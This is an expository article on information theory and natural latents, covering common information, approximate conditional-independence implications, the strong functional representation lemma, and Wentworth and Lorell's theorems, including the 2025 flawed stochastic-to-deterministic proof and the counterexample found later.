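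On infinite alphabets, maximal correlation can be 1 even though no common part exists. For example, one observer might see an infinite sequence of independent bits while the other sees a copy in which the i-th bit is independently wrong with probability 10⁻ⁱ. They can agree as reliably as they like by choosing a bit far enough along, but never with certainty. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) notes that the maximal correlation of a jointly Gaussian pair is the absolute value of its ordinary correlation, so two jointly Gaussian measurements with a correlation of 0.999 have no common part.

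Exact common information poorly describes what noisy observers share. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran generalised it to include information that is "almost common".

### The double Markov property

The *double Markov property* is about a third variable Z that depends on the pair in a redundant way. If

I(X;Z|Y) = 0 and I(Y;Z|X) = 0

then there is a variable W such that

H(W|X) = 0, H(W|Y) = 0 and I(Z;X,Y|W) = 0

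If neither observable adds anything about Z once the other is known, then some label W that each observable determines contains everything they reveal about Z. The result appears as an exercise in the 1981 textbook by Imre Csiszár and János Körner. Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*, prove it by grouping pairs (x,y) that give the same distribution for Z and using W to label the groups.

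The same grouping turns an exact stochastic natural latent V into an exact deterministic one. With V in place of Z, the two premises mean that V has no redundancy error, and if V also mediates perfectly, W is the deterministic natural latent. So the exact theorem was decades old when Wentworth and Lorell began their work on natural latents, but they needed a version that tolerates errors.

Boege explains why statisticians care about the exact property too. If the drawing of possible values is one connected piece, W is constant, so Z must be independent of X and Y together. Several results about graphical models, which represent dependence between variables as a network, rely on this inference.

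Any useful approximate version has to let H(W|X) and H(W|Y) be small instead of zero. For example, let Y be a copy of a fair bit X that is wrong one time in a thousand, and let Z be X itself. The premises hold within 0.011 bits, but the only variable that X and Y each determine exactly is a constant. Given a constant, Z still contains a full bit of information about X.

### Implications that tolerate small errors

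The same problem comes up in databases. In a table of addresses, the postcode should determine the city, but a few typing errors can break this rule. If several rules imply another when they hold exactly, we want to know how badly the implied rule can fail when they only nearly hold.

Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, posed this as a general question about conditional independence. An *exact implication* has premises σ₁, σ₂, … and a conclusion τ, each of them a conditional mutual information or a conditional entropy. If every σ is zero, then τ is zero. The implication *relaxes* if there is a finite constant λ such that

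τ ≤ λ(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

for every distribution. For example, I(A;B) = 0 and I(A;C|B) = 0 together imply I(A;C) = 0. By the chain rule, I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B) + I(A;C|B), so this implication relaxes with λ = 1.

Kenig and Suciu found that the constant depends on the kind of implication. In the table, n is the number of variables.

| Premises | Conclusion | Constant λ |
|---|---|---|
| Each premise involves all n variables, or states that some variables determine others | Some variables determine others | 1 |
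| The same | Any conditional independence | At most n²/4 |
| Any, if the implication follows from Shannon's basic inequalities | Any conditional independence | Finite, at most (2ⁿ)! |
| Any | Any conditional independence | Sometimes no finite constant |

None of the finite constants depends on alphabet size. But the constant (2ⁿ)! is about 21 trillion for four variables, and Kenig and Suciu do not know how close it is to the smallest constant that works. They give an example that needs a constant of 3, so 1 is not always enough.

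The table omits the step from a stochastic to a deterministic natural latent. Each of the three premises involves all the variables X, Y and V, which would be the favourable case. But the conclusion is that a new variable exists, and Kenig and Suciu's theorems concern only existing variables. Kaced and Romashchenko similarly observe that, in a proof using the double Markov property, every step except the construction of W follows from the basic inequalities.

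### An implication with no finite constant

The implication that does not relax involves four variables. If

I(C;D|A) = I(C;D|B) = I(A;B) = I(B;C|D) = 0

then I(C;D) = 0. Kenig and Suciu adapted it from an example by Kaced and Romashchenko, who call an inequality *essentially conditional* if it holds when certain quantities are exactly zero but no finite constant extends it to the case where they are merely small. The counterexample uses only four outcomes, where ε is a small positive number:

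| A | B | C | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 − ε |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 − ε |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ε |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ε |

Three of the premises hold exactly. B is a fair bit whatever A is, so I(A;B) = 0. If we know A, then either C or D is certain, because C must be 0 when A is 0 and D must be 0 when A is 1. A variable whose value is certain shares no information with any other, so I(C;D|A) = 0. Likewise, I(C;D|B) = 0, because D must be 0 when B is 0 and C must be 0 when B is 1.

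The remaining premise fails slightly. Given D = 0, B and C are never both 1, although they would be with probability about 4ε² if they were independent. I(B;C|D) is therefore only about 2.9ε² bits. But when C = 1, which has probability ε, D cannot be 1, whereas otherwise D = 1 about half the time. Observing C = 1 therefore provides about one bit of information about D, so I(C;D) is about ε bits.

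| ε | I(B;C|D), the only violated premise (bits) | I(C;D), the conclusion (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.079 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.00029 | 0.0098 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000029 | 0.0010 | 346 |

The ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no finite λ works. Large alphabets are not the cause, since all four variables are single bits. Similarly, on the curve y = x², y = 0 forces x to be 0, but y = 0.0001 allows x to be 0.01.

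The conclusion does still go to zero in this example, only more slowly than the premises. František Matúš had proved an inequality that explains why. For every positive whole number k,

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + (k+3)/2 × I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + (k−1)/2 × I(B;C|D) + (1/k) × I(B;D|C)

The last term is not one of the premises. We can make it as small as we like by increasing k, but a larger k raises the constants on two of the premises. With ε = 0.01, the best choice is k = 80, which gives a bound of 0.023 bits, compared with a true value of 0.0098.

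Kenig and Suciu proved that something like this is always possible. If an implication also holds for limits of the entropies of actual distributions, then for every η > 0 there is a finite λ such that

τ ≤ λ(σ₁ + σ₂ + …) + η × H(all variables)

The total entropy in the last term makes the bound depend on alphabet size again. Two passages of 1,000 tokens can have a total entropy of 33,200 bits, so keeping that term below 0.01 bits may require an η of 0.0000003, and λ can then become very large.

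Another of Kaced and Romashchenko's examples bears directly on natural latents. They derive an essentially conditional inequality from the double Markov property, using only Shannon's basic inequalities for the other steps. In their counterexample, the premises of the double Markov property fail by an amount proportional to ε³, while the inequality fails by about 2.9ε². The basic inequalities would carry small errors in W through the proof with fixed constants, so if those errors were at most proportional to the errors in the premises, the inequality could fail only by an amount proportional to ε³. Therefore, there is no constant C such that two stochastic redundancy errors with total δ always guarantee a W for which H(W|X), H(W|Y) and I(Z;X,Y|W) are all at most Cδ.

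This would be very bad news for natural latents if redundancy were their only condition. But they must also mediate, and with mediation the inequality that failed does relax. Csirmaz's proof uses a result that Makarychev and colleagues published in 2002. For any latent Z and any two further variables U and V,

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Y|U) + I(X;Y|V) + I(U;V) + I(X;Z|Y) + I(Y;Z|X) + I(X;Y|Z)

The last three terms are the errors of Z as a stochastic natural latent, and each has a coefficient of 1. So Kaced and Romashchenko's counterexample does not rule out a theorem with a universal constant for natural latents, though the inequality does not prove one either.

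It can also give a lower limit on the error of every possible latent. If we can find a U and V for which the first three terms on the right add up to less than I(X;Y), the difference is such a limit. Csirmaz's choice of U and V shows that any latent for Ann's and Ben's reports has a total error of at least 0.013 bits. This limit is weak compared with the 0.32-bit error of a constant latent, but it applies to latents with any number of values.

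### Separating a variable from its noise

A stochastic latent may depend on an observable only in a noisy way. One way to make it deterministic is to separate out the noise, by writing the latent as a function of the observable and an independent source of randomness. This is always possible, and the *strong functional representation lemma* limits how much the randomness has to do with the observable once the result is known. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, proved that whenever X and Y have finite mutual information, we can compute Y from X together with a random source Z that is independent of X, chosen so that

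I(X;Z|Y) ≤ log₂(I(X;Y) + 1) + 4

An equivalent form is H(Y|Z) ≤ I(X;Y) + log₂(I(X;Y) + 1) + 4. Suppose Alice sees X and wants Bob to generate a Y with the right distribution given X. The bound implies that if they share the random source Z in advance, Alice needs to send only slightly more than I(X;Y) bits on average.

Li and El Gamal's construction works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob share an endless list of candidates drawn at random from the overall distribution of Y. Each has a random arrival time, with one arrival per unit of time on average, and the list is in order of arrival. This list is Z.
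2. Alice sees X = x. She divides each candidate's arrival time by r, the ratio of the candidate's probability given x to its overall probability.
3. She picks the candidate with the smallest result and sends Bob its position K in the list.

Alice's pick has exactly the distribution of Y given x. If the pick is r times as likely given x as overall, then on average at most r candidates come before it, so log₂ K is typically about log₂ r. The average of log₂ r is I(X;Y). The extra logarithm appears because K has no upper limit, and a code for whole numbers of any size must use some bits to indicate how large the number is.

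The argument does not use the number of possible values of Y, because Alice sends a position in a list rather than the value itself. It uses only the ratio r, which is defined for real numbers and infinite sequences as well as finite alphabets. If X and Y are 1,000-token passages that share 100 bits, Bob's remaining uncertainty about Y is at most 111 bits, although Y could take about 16,600 bits to write down.

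The logarithm is necessary. Li and El Gamal give examples with arbitrarily large mutual information in which every choice of Z has I(X;Z|Y) of at least log₂(I(X;Y) + 1) − 1. Later work has therefore concentrated on the constants. The latest result is by Li (2026), in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, who proved two simple bounds, writing I for I(X;Y):

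H(Y|Z) < I + log₂(I + 2) + 1

H(Y|Z) < I + log₂(I + 4) + 0.24

For the passages that share 100 bits, the better of these reduces 111 bits to 107. Li also found that, for large I, the best possible constant term in a bound that depends only on I is about 0.08 bits, which disproved an earlier conjecture that it was about −0.53. Li and El Gamal's original construction is always within 1.44 bits of the smallest possible H(Y|Z).

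An extra bit or two hardly matters when I is 100 bits, but it matters a great deal when the quantities are hundredths of a bit. Even the exact optimum is not proportional to I when I is small. Suppose X is a fair coin and Y is Ann's report of it. Her errors have the same distribution as if she copied the coin with probability 0.8 and otherwise answered at random. If Z records whether she copies and, when she doesn't, her random answer, then H(Y|Z) is 0.8 bits, and Li and El Gamal's results imply that no other Z does better. The mutual information is 0.53 bits.

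If Ann is right only 51% of the time, she copies the coin with probability 0.02, so H(Y|Z) is 0.02 bits, but the mutual information is only 0.0003 bits. Their ratio has risen from 1.5 to about 70, and it keeps rising as her reports get closer to guesswork. So although the lemma has no alphabet factor, it cannot by itself turn an error of ε into one of at most Cε.

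## Natural latents and their first error bounds, 2021 to 2025

Gács, Körner and Wyner asked what two correlated variables have in common. John Wentworth started from a more physical question, asking which facts about one part of the world still matter far away from it.

### Information at a distance

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth compared the world to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, … the versions that successive players hear. By the data processing inequality, the mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) never increases as n grows. It can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and each whisper late in the line loses almost no information about M₀.

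Wentworth then showed that if a step is lossless, so that Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain exactly the same information about M₀, some function of Mₙ always equals some function of Mₙ₊₁. This shared value contains everything that either message reveals about M₀. The shared value in the proof is the probability distribution of M₀ given the message, which groups messages in the same way as the proof of the double Markov property.

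In a physical system, information might pass through layers of air between a hot toaster and a distant thermometer, or through the states of a gas at successive times. Chaos soon destroys almost everything we knew about the molecules of an isolated gas, but their number and total energy do not change. Wentworth believes that most human abstractions summarize information that survives in this way.

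The constraint has to be exact only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first one, discards the original, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent random error of standard deviation σ in every cut. No string exactly matches the one it was copied from. But the average length changes less with each generation, because each generation averages over twice as many errors as the last. In the limit, the average still matches the original length to within an error of standard deviation σ.

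*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, also from 2021, is about the form of a distribution that has a short summary. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of some data that keeps everything relevant to an unknown parameter. For independent draws from a normal distribution, the sample mean and sample variance are sufficient, however many draws there are. The classical theorem of Koopman, Pitman and Darmois is that independent, identically distributed data have a summary of fixed length only if their distribution has the *exponential family* form

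P(x|θ) = (1/Z(θ)) × exp(f(θ)·Σ g(xᵢ)) × Π h(xᵢ)

in which the data affect our estimate of the parameter θ only through the sum of the vectors g(xᵢ).

Wentworth extended the result to data that are neither independent nor identically distributed, as long as each variable interacts directly with only a few others. Some variables may then be exceptions to the exponential form. If the summary has D numbers and each variable has at most k immediate neighbours, there are fewer than k²D exceptions, however many variables the system has. For a circuit of simple logic gates, k is 6, so a summary of ten numbers allows fewer than 360 exceptions.

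A reader objected that a single real number can encode any list of real numbers, which would make D meaningless. The proof takes derivatives, so it seems to need smooth summaries, which rule out such encodings. Wentworth expected small violations of the premises to cause only small violations of the conclusion, but gave no bound.

### The missing finite versions

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Jenner, Lang and Chan wrote out formal proofs of both theorems and questioned how much the theorems establish. One of their main objections was that the Telephone Theorem describes only an infinite limit, whereas useful abstractions exist at finite distances. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away but is lost at the distance of another galaxy, so a theory that keeps only the information that survives at unlimited distance leaves it out. They also pointed out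 that no theorem yet showed that the surviving information is small compared with the system, though Wentworth had called this claim basically proven.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares made a similar objection to another of Wentworth's theorems, which defines redundant information as whatever remains when we repeatedly pick one variable and redraw it from its distribution given all the others. Soares found that the theorem needed infinitely many variables, and that the information in the infinite system could differ from the limit of the information in finite ones. The theorem therefore could not explain a concept like "window", because there are only finitely many windows.

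In the gas example, if two chunks disagree about hot and cold one time in a thousand, redrawing each in turn will eventually flip the temperature. After enough rounds, the system's state no longer depends on its starting temperature, so this definition wrongly implies that temperature isn't redundant at all.

Soares thought someone could probably repair the theorem. He was less hopeful about the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois result, because it assumes that a short summary exists, which is what he wanted explained.

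Wentworth largely agreed with these criticisms. He replied that finite approximations were the right goal and had become a major focus of his work. He said he had kept his proofs informal because he did not yet know the best way to handle approximation. He later added that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

Constants are a problem for a finite Telephone Theorem. Suppose a thermometer near the toaster shows a whole number from 1 to 1,000, with each number equally likely. The probability that the toaster is on rises evenly from 1/4 at the lowest reading to 3/4 at the highest. The next thermometer shows either the same number or one more, with equal probability. This step loses only about 0.0000002 bits of information about the toaster.

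Any non-constant label computed from the first reading must change between some pair of neighbouring numbers. The second reading then leaves at least 0.001 bits of uncertainty about the label, which is about 5,000 times the loss. A constant label leaves no uncertainty but discards all 0.06 bits that the reading contained about the toaster. The factor of 5,000 grows in proportion to the number of marks on the scale, so no fixed multiple of the loss bounds the uncertainty for every alphabet.

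### Measuring the error of a diagram

Natural latents replace the infinite limit with an error in bits. Wentworth and Lorell write their conditions as *Bayes nets*, which are diagrams with an arrow into each variable from the variables it directly depends on, called its parents. The diagram X ← Λ → Y stands for the equation

P(Λ,X,Y) = P(Λ) P(X|Λ) P(Y|Λ)

which holds exactly when Λ mediates perfectly between X and Y. The error of a diagram is the KL divergence of the true distribution P from the product on the right-hand side. If we list the variables so that parents always come before their children, the chain rule splits this error into one term per variable:

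error = Σ I(variable; all earlier variables | its parents)

Each term is the information the earlier variables still provide about a variable once we know its parents. For X ← Λ → Y, the only term that can be nonzero is I(X;Y|Λ), the mediation error.

On a finite alphabet, a diagram's error is always finite, because the product uses P's conditional probabilities and is positive wherever P is. Rare events therefore don't cause the problems at this stage that they can cause when comparing two unrelated distributions.

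This framework can also handle a conserved quantity without taking an infinite limit. Suppose that after some number of steps, one part of a system's state has almost certainly stayed the same and the rest has almost completely mixed. Wentworth and Lorell expect the part that stayed the same to be an approximate natural latent between the first and last states. If that part occasionally changes, its redundancy error rises by a fraction of a bit, and it can still count as an abstraction.

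### The proof rules

Proofs about natural latents combine and alter diagrams by four rules.

The *Frankenstein rule* combines several diagrams into one. If a single ordering of the variables is consistent with all the diagrams, we can take each variable's incoming arrows from any of them, and the new diagram's error is at most the sum of the original diagrams' errors. This is because each term of the new error appears in one of the original errors, and the terms we leave out cannot be negative.

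For example, the diagram A → C ← B has error I(A;B), and A → B → C has error I(A;C|B). If we take B's incoming arrows from the first diagram, where it has none, and C's from the second, we get a diagram with A unconnected and a single arrow B → C. Its error is I(A;B) + I(A;C|B), exactly the sum of the two original errors.

*Factorization transfer* uses a simplified model Q to bound a diagram's error under a distribution P. If Q satisfies the diagram exactly, that error is at most D(P‖Q). This holds because subtracting the error from D(P‖Q) leaves the average divergence between P's and Q's conditional probabilities for each variable given its parents, which cannot be negative. For example, if Q treats X and Y as exactly independent given Λ, and D(P‖Q) over all three variables is 0.01 bits, then the mediation error of Λ under P is at most 0.01 bits.

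By the *bookkeeping rule*, if every distribution that satisfies one diagram exactly also satisfies another, then the second diagram's error is no larger than the first's. This follows from factorization transfer, with the product for the first diagram as Q. Adding an arrow therefore never increases the error, as long as it creates no loop. The diagrams X ← Λ → Y and X → Λ → Y have the same error because each implies the other.

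The last rule, the *dangly bit lemma*, deals with determinism. Suppose X nearly determines W, so that H(W|X) is small. We can then add a copy of W to any diagram that contains X, with a single arrow from X to W. If Z stands for all the other variables in the diagram, the error rises by

I(W;Z|X) = H(W|X) − H(W|X,Z) ≤ H(W|X)

All four proofs use only the chain rule and non-negativity, so the bounds don't depend on alphabet size. The constant in a finished theorem depends only on how often the proof uses each premise. The dangly bit lemma requires discrete variables because it drops the term H(W|X,Z), which can be negative for continuous variables.

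### A mediator determines whatever is redundant

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that each observable determines a *redund*. Their main theorem, Mediator Determines Redund, connects any mediator Λ with any redund Λ′. For two observables, it is

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Λ′|X) + H(Λ′|Y)

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, which proved a version in 2024, pictures Λ as a pipe between X and Y. If the same information is present at both ends, it must have gone through the pipe. The inequality takes three steps to prove:

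1. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is the part that X would remove plus the part that would remain: H(Λ′|Λ) = I(X;Λ′|Λ) + H(Λ′|X,Λ). The second part is at most H(Λ′|X).
2. Learning Y as well as Λ′ cannot reduce the information we have about X, so I(X;Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y,Λ′|Λ) = I(X;Y|Λ) + I(X;Λ′|Y,Λ).
3. The last term in step 2 is at most H(Λ′|Y,Λ), which is at most H(Λ′|Y).

Adding these up gives the theorem. The proof by diagrams starts from X ← Λ → Y and applies the dangly bit lemma twice, attaching one copy of Λ′ to X and another to Y. Removing X and Y leaves an arrow from Λ to each copy of Λ′, and the error of that diagram is H(Λ′|Λ).

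Each error has a coefficient of 1, and none can be smaller. If X, Y and Λ′ are copies of one fair coin and Λ is constant, then H(Λ′|Λ) and the mediation error are both 1 bit, while the redundancy errors are zero. If Y is instead an unrelated coin, the mediation error falls to zero and H(Λ′|Y) rises to 1 bit. Swapping X and Y in this second example shows that the coefficient of H(Λ′|X) can't be smaller either.

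Let Γ be a deterministic natural latent, which is both a mediator and a redund. Because Γ is a redund, every other mediator nearly determines it, so Γ is the smallest mediator, up to the errors. Because Γ is also a mediator, it nearly determines every other redund, so it is the largest redund, again up to the errors.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these properties would lead many different systems to use natural latents. A system that has to predict Y from X through a narrow channel should tend to keep the smallest mediator, and one that must not rely on any single input should tend to track the largest redund. They offer this as intuition, and the theorem does not establish what any learning process will find.

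Uniqueness follows by applying the theorem in both directions. If Γ₁ and Γ₂ are both deterministic natural latents, then

H(Γ₁|Γ₂) + H(Γ₂|Γ₁) ≤ total error of Γ₁ + total error of Γ₂

For the gas whose chunks disagree one time in a thousand, Γ₁ could be the hot-or-cold label of chunk X and Γ₂ the label of chunk Y. Each has a total error of 0.011 bits. The bound is 0.023 bits, which is exactly how much the two labels differ.

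### Translating between two agents

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the world that make the same predictions about X and Y. The theorem assumes this agreement is perfect, though in real models it never is. Alice's latent Γ and Bob's latent Λ each mediate between X and Y. Alice wants a guarantee that Γ is a function of Λ, whichever mediator Bob uses.

If Γ is a natural latent, she has one. By the main theorem,

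H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y)

Γ exists only in Alice's model and Λ only in Bob's, so neither model specifies how the two latents are related. The bound still holds for every joint distribution consistent with both models, because each term on its right-hand side contains only one of the latents.

The converse holds because Bob can use X itself as his latent. X mediates perfectly between X and Y, so if Alice's guarantee holds within ε for every perfect mediator, it holds for X, and H(Γ|X) ≤ ε. The same argument with Y gives H(Γ|Y) ≤ ε. Γ must therefore satisfy redundancy as well as mediation, so only natural latents can provide the guarantee. A guarantee within ε implies redundancy errors of at most ε each. In the other direction, redundancy errors of that size imply a guarantee within 2ε when Bob's latent mediates perfectly.

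The theorem guarantees that Alice's latent can be worked out from Bob's, but it doesn't guarantee the reverse. If Alice uses temperature and Bob uses the complete molecular state of one chunk, Alice's latent is easy to work out from Bob's, but Bob's contains much more detail. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to make concepts last. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly and its concepts are natural latents between them, any new theory that fully explains how those parts are related must contain the old concepts in some form.

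Two of the criticisms that Jenner and colleagues made of the earlier theory still apply here. Information theory does not account for how much computation a task requires. A cryptographic function can scramble a message so that the output determines the input, although nobody could recover the input in practice. H(Γ|Λ) = 0 can therefore hold even when no one could carry out the translation. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap.

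Their other criticism was that the definitions depend on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in those variables the redundancy can disappear. Wentworth answered that physical interactions are local, which gives strong reasons to divide the world into patches of space. Jenner was not fully convinced, since the centre of mass is also a reasonable variable. The translation theorem avoids the dispute by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on X and Y.

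### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the main theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which tells her whether heads or tails was more common. She does the same with another 1,000 flips. X is the first batch, Y is the second, and the mediator Λ is the bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero.

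The redund Λ′ is the median of the first batch. X determines it exactly, so H(Λ′|X) = 0. Y predicts it with high probability, but when the coin is nearly fair, one batch may have more heads than tails and the other more tails than heads. H(Λ′|Y) depends only on the number of heads in each batch. Every total from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely for Y, and the distribution of X's total given Y's has an exact formula. A short program that sums over all 1,001² combinations gives 0.058 bits.

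A rough estimate gives a similar result. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03. The probability that the true bias is within 0.03 of one half is about 0.06, and in that case the median is uncertain by up to 1 bit. Otherwise the median is nearly certain, so its average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

The published theorem uses the larger of the two redundancy errors twice, so it shows that the bias determines the first median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two errors separately, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise, reduces the bound to 0.058 bits, the same bound that the inequality above gives directly. This is close to the true value of H(Λ′|Λ), which is about 0.041 bits.

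Each batch is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a bound with a logarithmic factor would have been at least 58 bits, even though the median has only 1 bit of entropy.

However, the median is not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because each gives a fairly precise estimate of the bias, and the median leaves about 2.9 of those bits unexplained. The theorem still applies to the median because a redund does not have to mediate.

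### More than two observables

The theorem also covers longer lists of observables X₁, …, Xₙ, but the proven error bound grows with n. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend splitting 1,000 rolls of a biased die into two groups of 500. The bias seems to be redundant even without grouping, since any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate of it as all 1,000, but the bound is poor at n = 1,000.

The example uses a weaker kind of redundancy than the main theorem, since it requires only that we can drop any one roll without losing much. If each observable alone nearly determines the latent, the bound need not grow with the number of observables, because we can pick any two, apply the theorem for two, and ignore the rest. But that doesn't help with dice, because a single roll reveals very little about the bias.

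Grouping mainly reduces the errors relative to the information the latent has to explain. For two single flips of Carol's coin, the two stochastic redundancy errors of the bias add up to five times the shared information. Two batches of 500 flips share about 3.4 bits, and each redundancy error is about 0.5 bits. These errors are larger than those for single flips, but together they are less than a third of the shared information.

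Grouping can also hide an abstraction. If Carol switches to an unrelated die after roll 500, each half of the data has a bias worth knowing, but the halves share no information, so the only natural latent between them is trivial. Putting the odd-numbered rolls in one group and the even-numbered rolls in the other would recover both biases.

### Latents with private noise

The clean guarantees require H(Γ|X) and H(Γ|Y) to be small, and latents in a Bayesian's model rarely meet this condition. After 1,000 flips, Carol still has only a probability distribution over the bias. Because the exact bias is a real number, both of its deterministic redundancy errors are infinite. The bias does fairly well as a stochastic latent, because once we know one batch, the other adds only about half a bit of information about the bias.

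In the March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic latents throughout and had to assume that Alice's and Bob's latents are independent given the observables. The main theorem can fail without this assumption. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coins, Alice's latent is a private coin toss, and Bob's latent records whether Alice's toss matches X. Bob's latent on its own is independent of X and Y, so both latents mediate perfectly and have no stochastic redundancy error. But anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out X from Alice's, so Alice's latent provides a full bit about the observables that Bob's does not, even though every error in the premises is zero.

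Alice can always make the assumption true by replacing her latent with a fresh draw from its distribution given both observables, using new random numbers. The theorem then limits how much this new latent, Λ′, can reveal about X and Y that Bob's latent Λ does not. The 2025 bound is twice the sum of the errors. With exact independence, the chain rule gives a tighter one:

I(Λ′;X,Y|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ′;X|Y) + I(Λ′;Y|X)

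This bound doesn't depend on alphabet size either, but its conclusion is weaker. Bob's latent contains nearly everything that Alice's reveals about the observables, but Bob may still be unable to tell what value Alice's latent has, because two stochastic natural latents can each contain their own coin toss. If Γ is a deterministic latent, the observables nearly determine it, so it can contain little private noise, and the independence assumption holds automatically up to a small error.

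For Carol's coin, a good deterministic latent is easy to find. The exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1.0 bit for two batches of 1,000 flips. We can replace it with the proportion of heads in the first batch, recording only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 it falls in. This latent has a total deterministic error of about 1.4 bits, mostly mediation error from the rounding. To extend the guarantees to Bayesian models in general, Wentworth and Lorell needed to show that a stochastic latent can always be replaced by a deterministic one whose error is at most a fixed multiple of the original error.

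## The 2025 proof that failed, and its repair under another divergence

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that every good stochastic natural latent has a good deterministic counterpart. They conjectured that if the three errors of a stochastic latent V are all at most ε, then some latent Γ has I(X;Y|Γ), H(Γ|X) and H(Γ|Y) all at most Cε, where C is the same small number for every distribution. They would have accepted a C of 2 or 3.

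Several people tried to build Γ by rounding or clustering the values of V, but it is hard to give a general rule for how coarse the rounding should be. For example, let X and Y be two flips of a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be k or 1 − k, and suppose the latent can be either this bias or a constant. To keep the largest error small, we should use the bias when k is below about 0.08 and the constant when k is between 0.08 and 0.5. A general rule would have to find such thresholds for every distribution.

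### The August 2025 proof

In August, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof with C = 9 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. A reader illustrated it with the temperature of a room (V), which affects whether someone has goosebumps (X) and whether a mirror is foggy (Y). If both change at about the same temperature, the mirror reveals nearly everything about the temperature that the mirror and the skin reveal together. Neither reveals the exact temperature, so V is a stochastic latent. The proof turns it into a deterministic one in three steps:

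1. Replace V with V′, a fresh draw from the distribution of V given Y. In the example, we look at the mirror and pick a random temperature typical of its state.
2. Improve V′ until it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no error can fall without another rising.
3. Merge any values of the improved latent that give the same distribution for X.

After step 1, X adds nothing about V′ once Y is known, so I(V′;X|Y) = 0. Wentworth and Lorell had a lemma stating that the other redundancy error, I(V′;Y|X), is at most 9ε. The same lemma covers the mediation error, I(X;Y|V), because drawing a new V from Y gives the same joint distribution as keeping V and drawing a new X from Y. If we treat X as the latent and V and Y as the observables, the mediation error becomes a redundancy error.

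Step 2 assumes that every combination of values has positive probability. At the optimum, no small change to P(v|x,y) can reduce a weighted sum of the errors. Comparing this condition for two latent values v₁ and v₂ that can occur with the same y gives an equation in which a function of x plus a function of y equals zero. Both functions must therefore be constant, so P(x|v₁) = P(x|v₂) for every x.

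Merging v₁ and v₂ then leaves the mediation error unchanged and cannot increase the redundancy errors. Once we have made every such merger, no two remaining values can occur with the same y. Y therefore determines the merged latent Γ exactly, and

H(Γ|X) = I(Γ;Y|X) ≤ 9ε

so the stochastic error has become a deterministic one at no extra cost. For the mirror, Γ would be roughly whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. The proof shows only that a suitable optimum exists, without giving a recipe for finding it.

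The later steps depend on the first. One author explained in the comments that when they optimised latents numerically without resampling, the results often lacked the structure that makes merging possible.

### The flaw in the resampling lemma

The lemma's proof uses the *squared Hellinger distance*, Σ(√p − √q)², where p and q are the probabilities that P and Q give to the same outcome. When P and Q are close enough, their KL divergence in natural units is about twice this quantity. Unlike KL divergence, the square root of this quantity, the Hellinger distance, obeys the triangle inequality, so the length of a path bounds the distance between its ends. Wentworth and Lorell found a path of three steps, each of length at most √(ε/2). Its total length is therefore at most 3√(ε/2), and twice the square of that bound is 9ε.

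To apply the approximation to errors of any size, the 2025 proof replaced V with a variable that equals V with probability z and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by z and leaves their ratios unchanged. Any counterexample would therefore give others with arbitrarily small errors, so proving the lemma for tiny errors seemed enough.

But the approximation requires p/q to be close to 1 for each outcome that matters, and shrinking both probabilities by the same factor z doesn't change their ratio. However small z is, an outcome contributes 2.2 times as much KL divergence as the approximation predicts if p is 100 times q, and 6.4 times as much if p is a million times q.

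Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the mistake in October 2025. They write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they had planned to try for the bounty themselves and studied the published proof hoping to improve its constant. It took them about 20 hours to find the flaw and several more days to verify it, partly because the counterexamples involve probabilities so small that ordinary computer arithmetic is unreliable. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar violations in their own searches but had attributed them to numerical error.

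The counterexamples need only three binary variables. The distribution below has the same parameters and limiting ratio as a family the four of them studied. Here b and c are tiny, and r is large.

| X | Y | Probability with V = 0 | Probability with V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | rb | b |
| 0 | 1 | c | c |
| 1 | 1 | about 1/2 | c |

X and Y almost always agree. V is a fair coin when both are 0, and almost always 0 when both are 1. When X = 1 and Y = 0, which has probability (r+1)b, V is also almost always 0, as we would predict from X.

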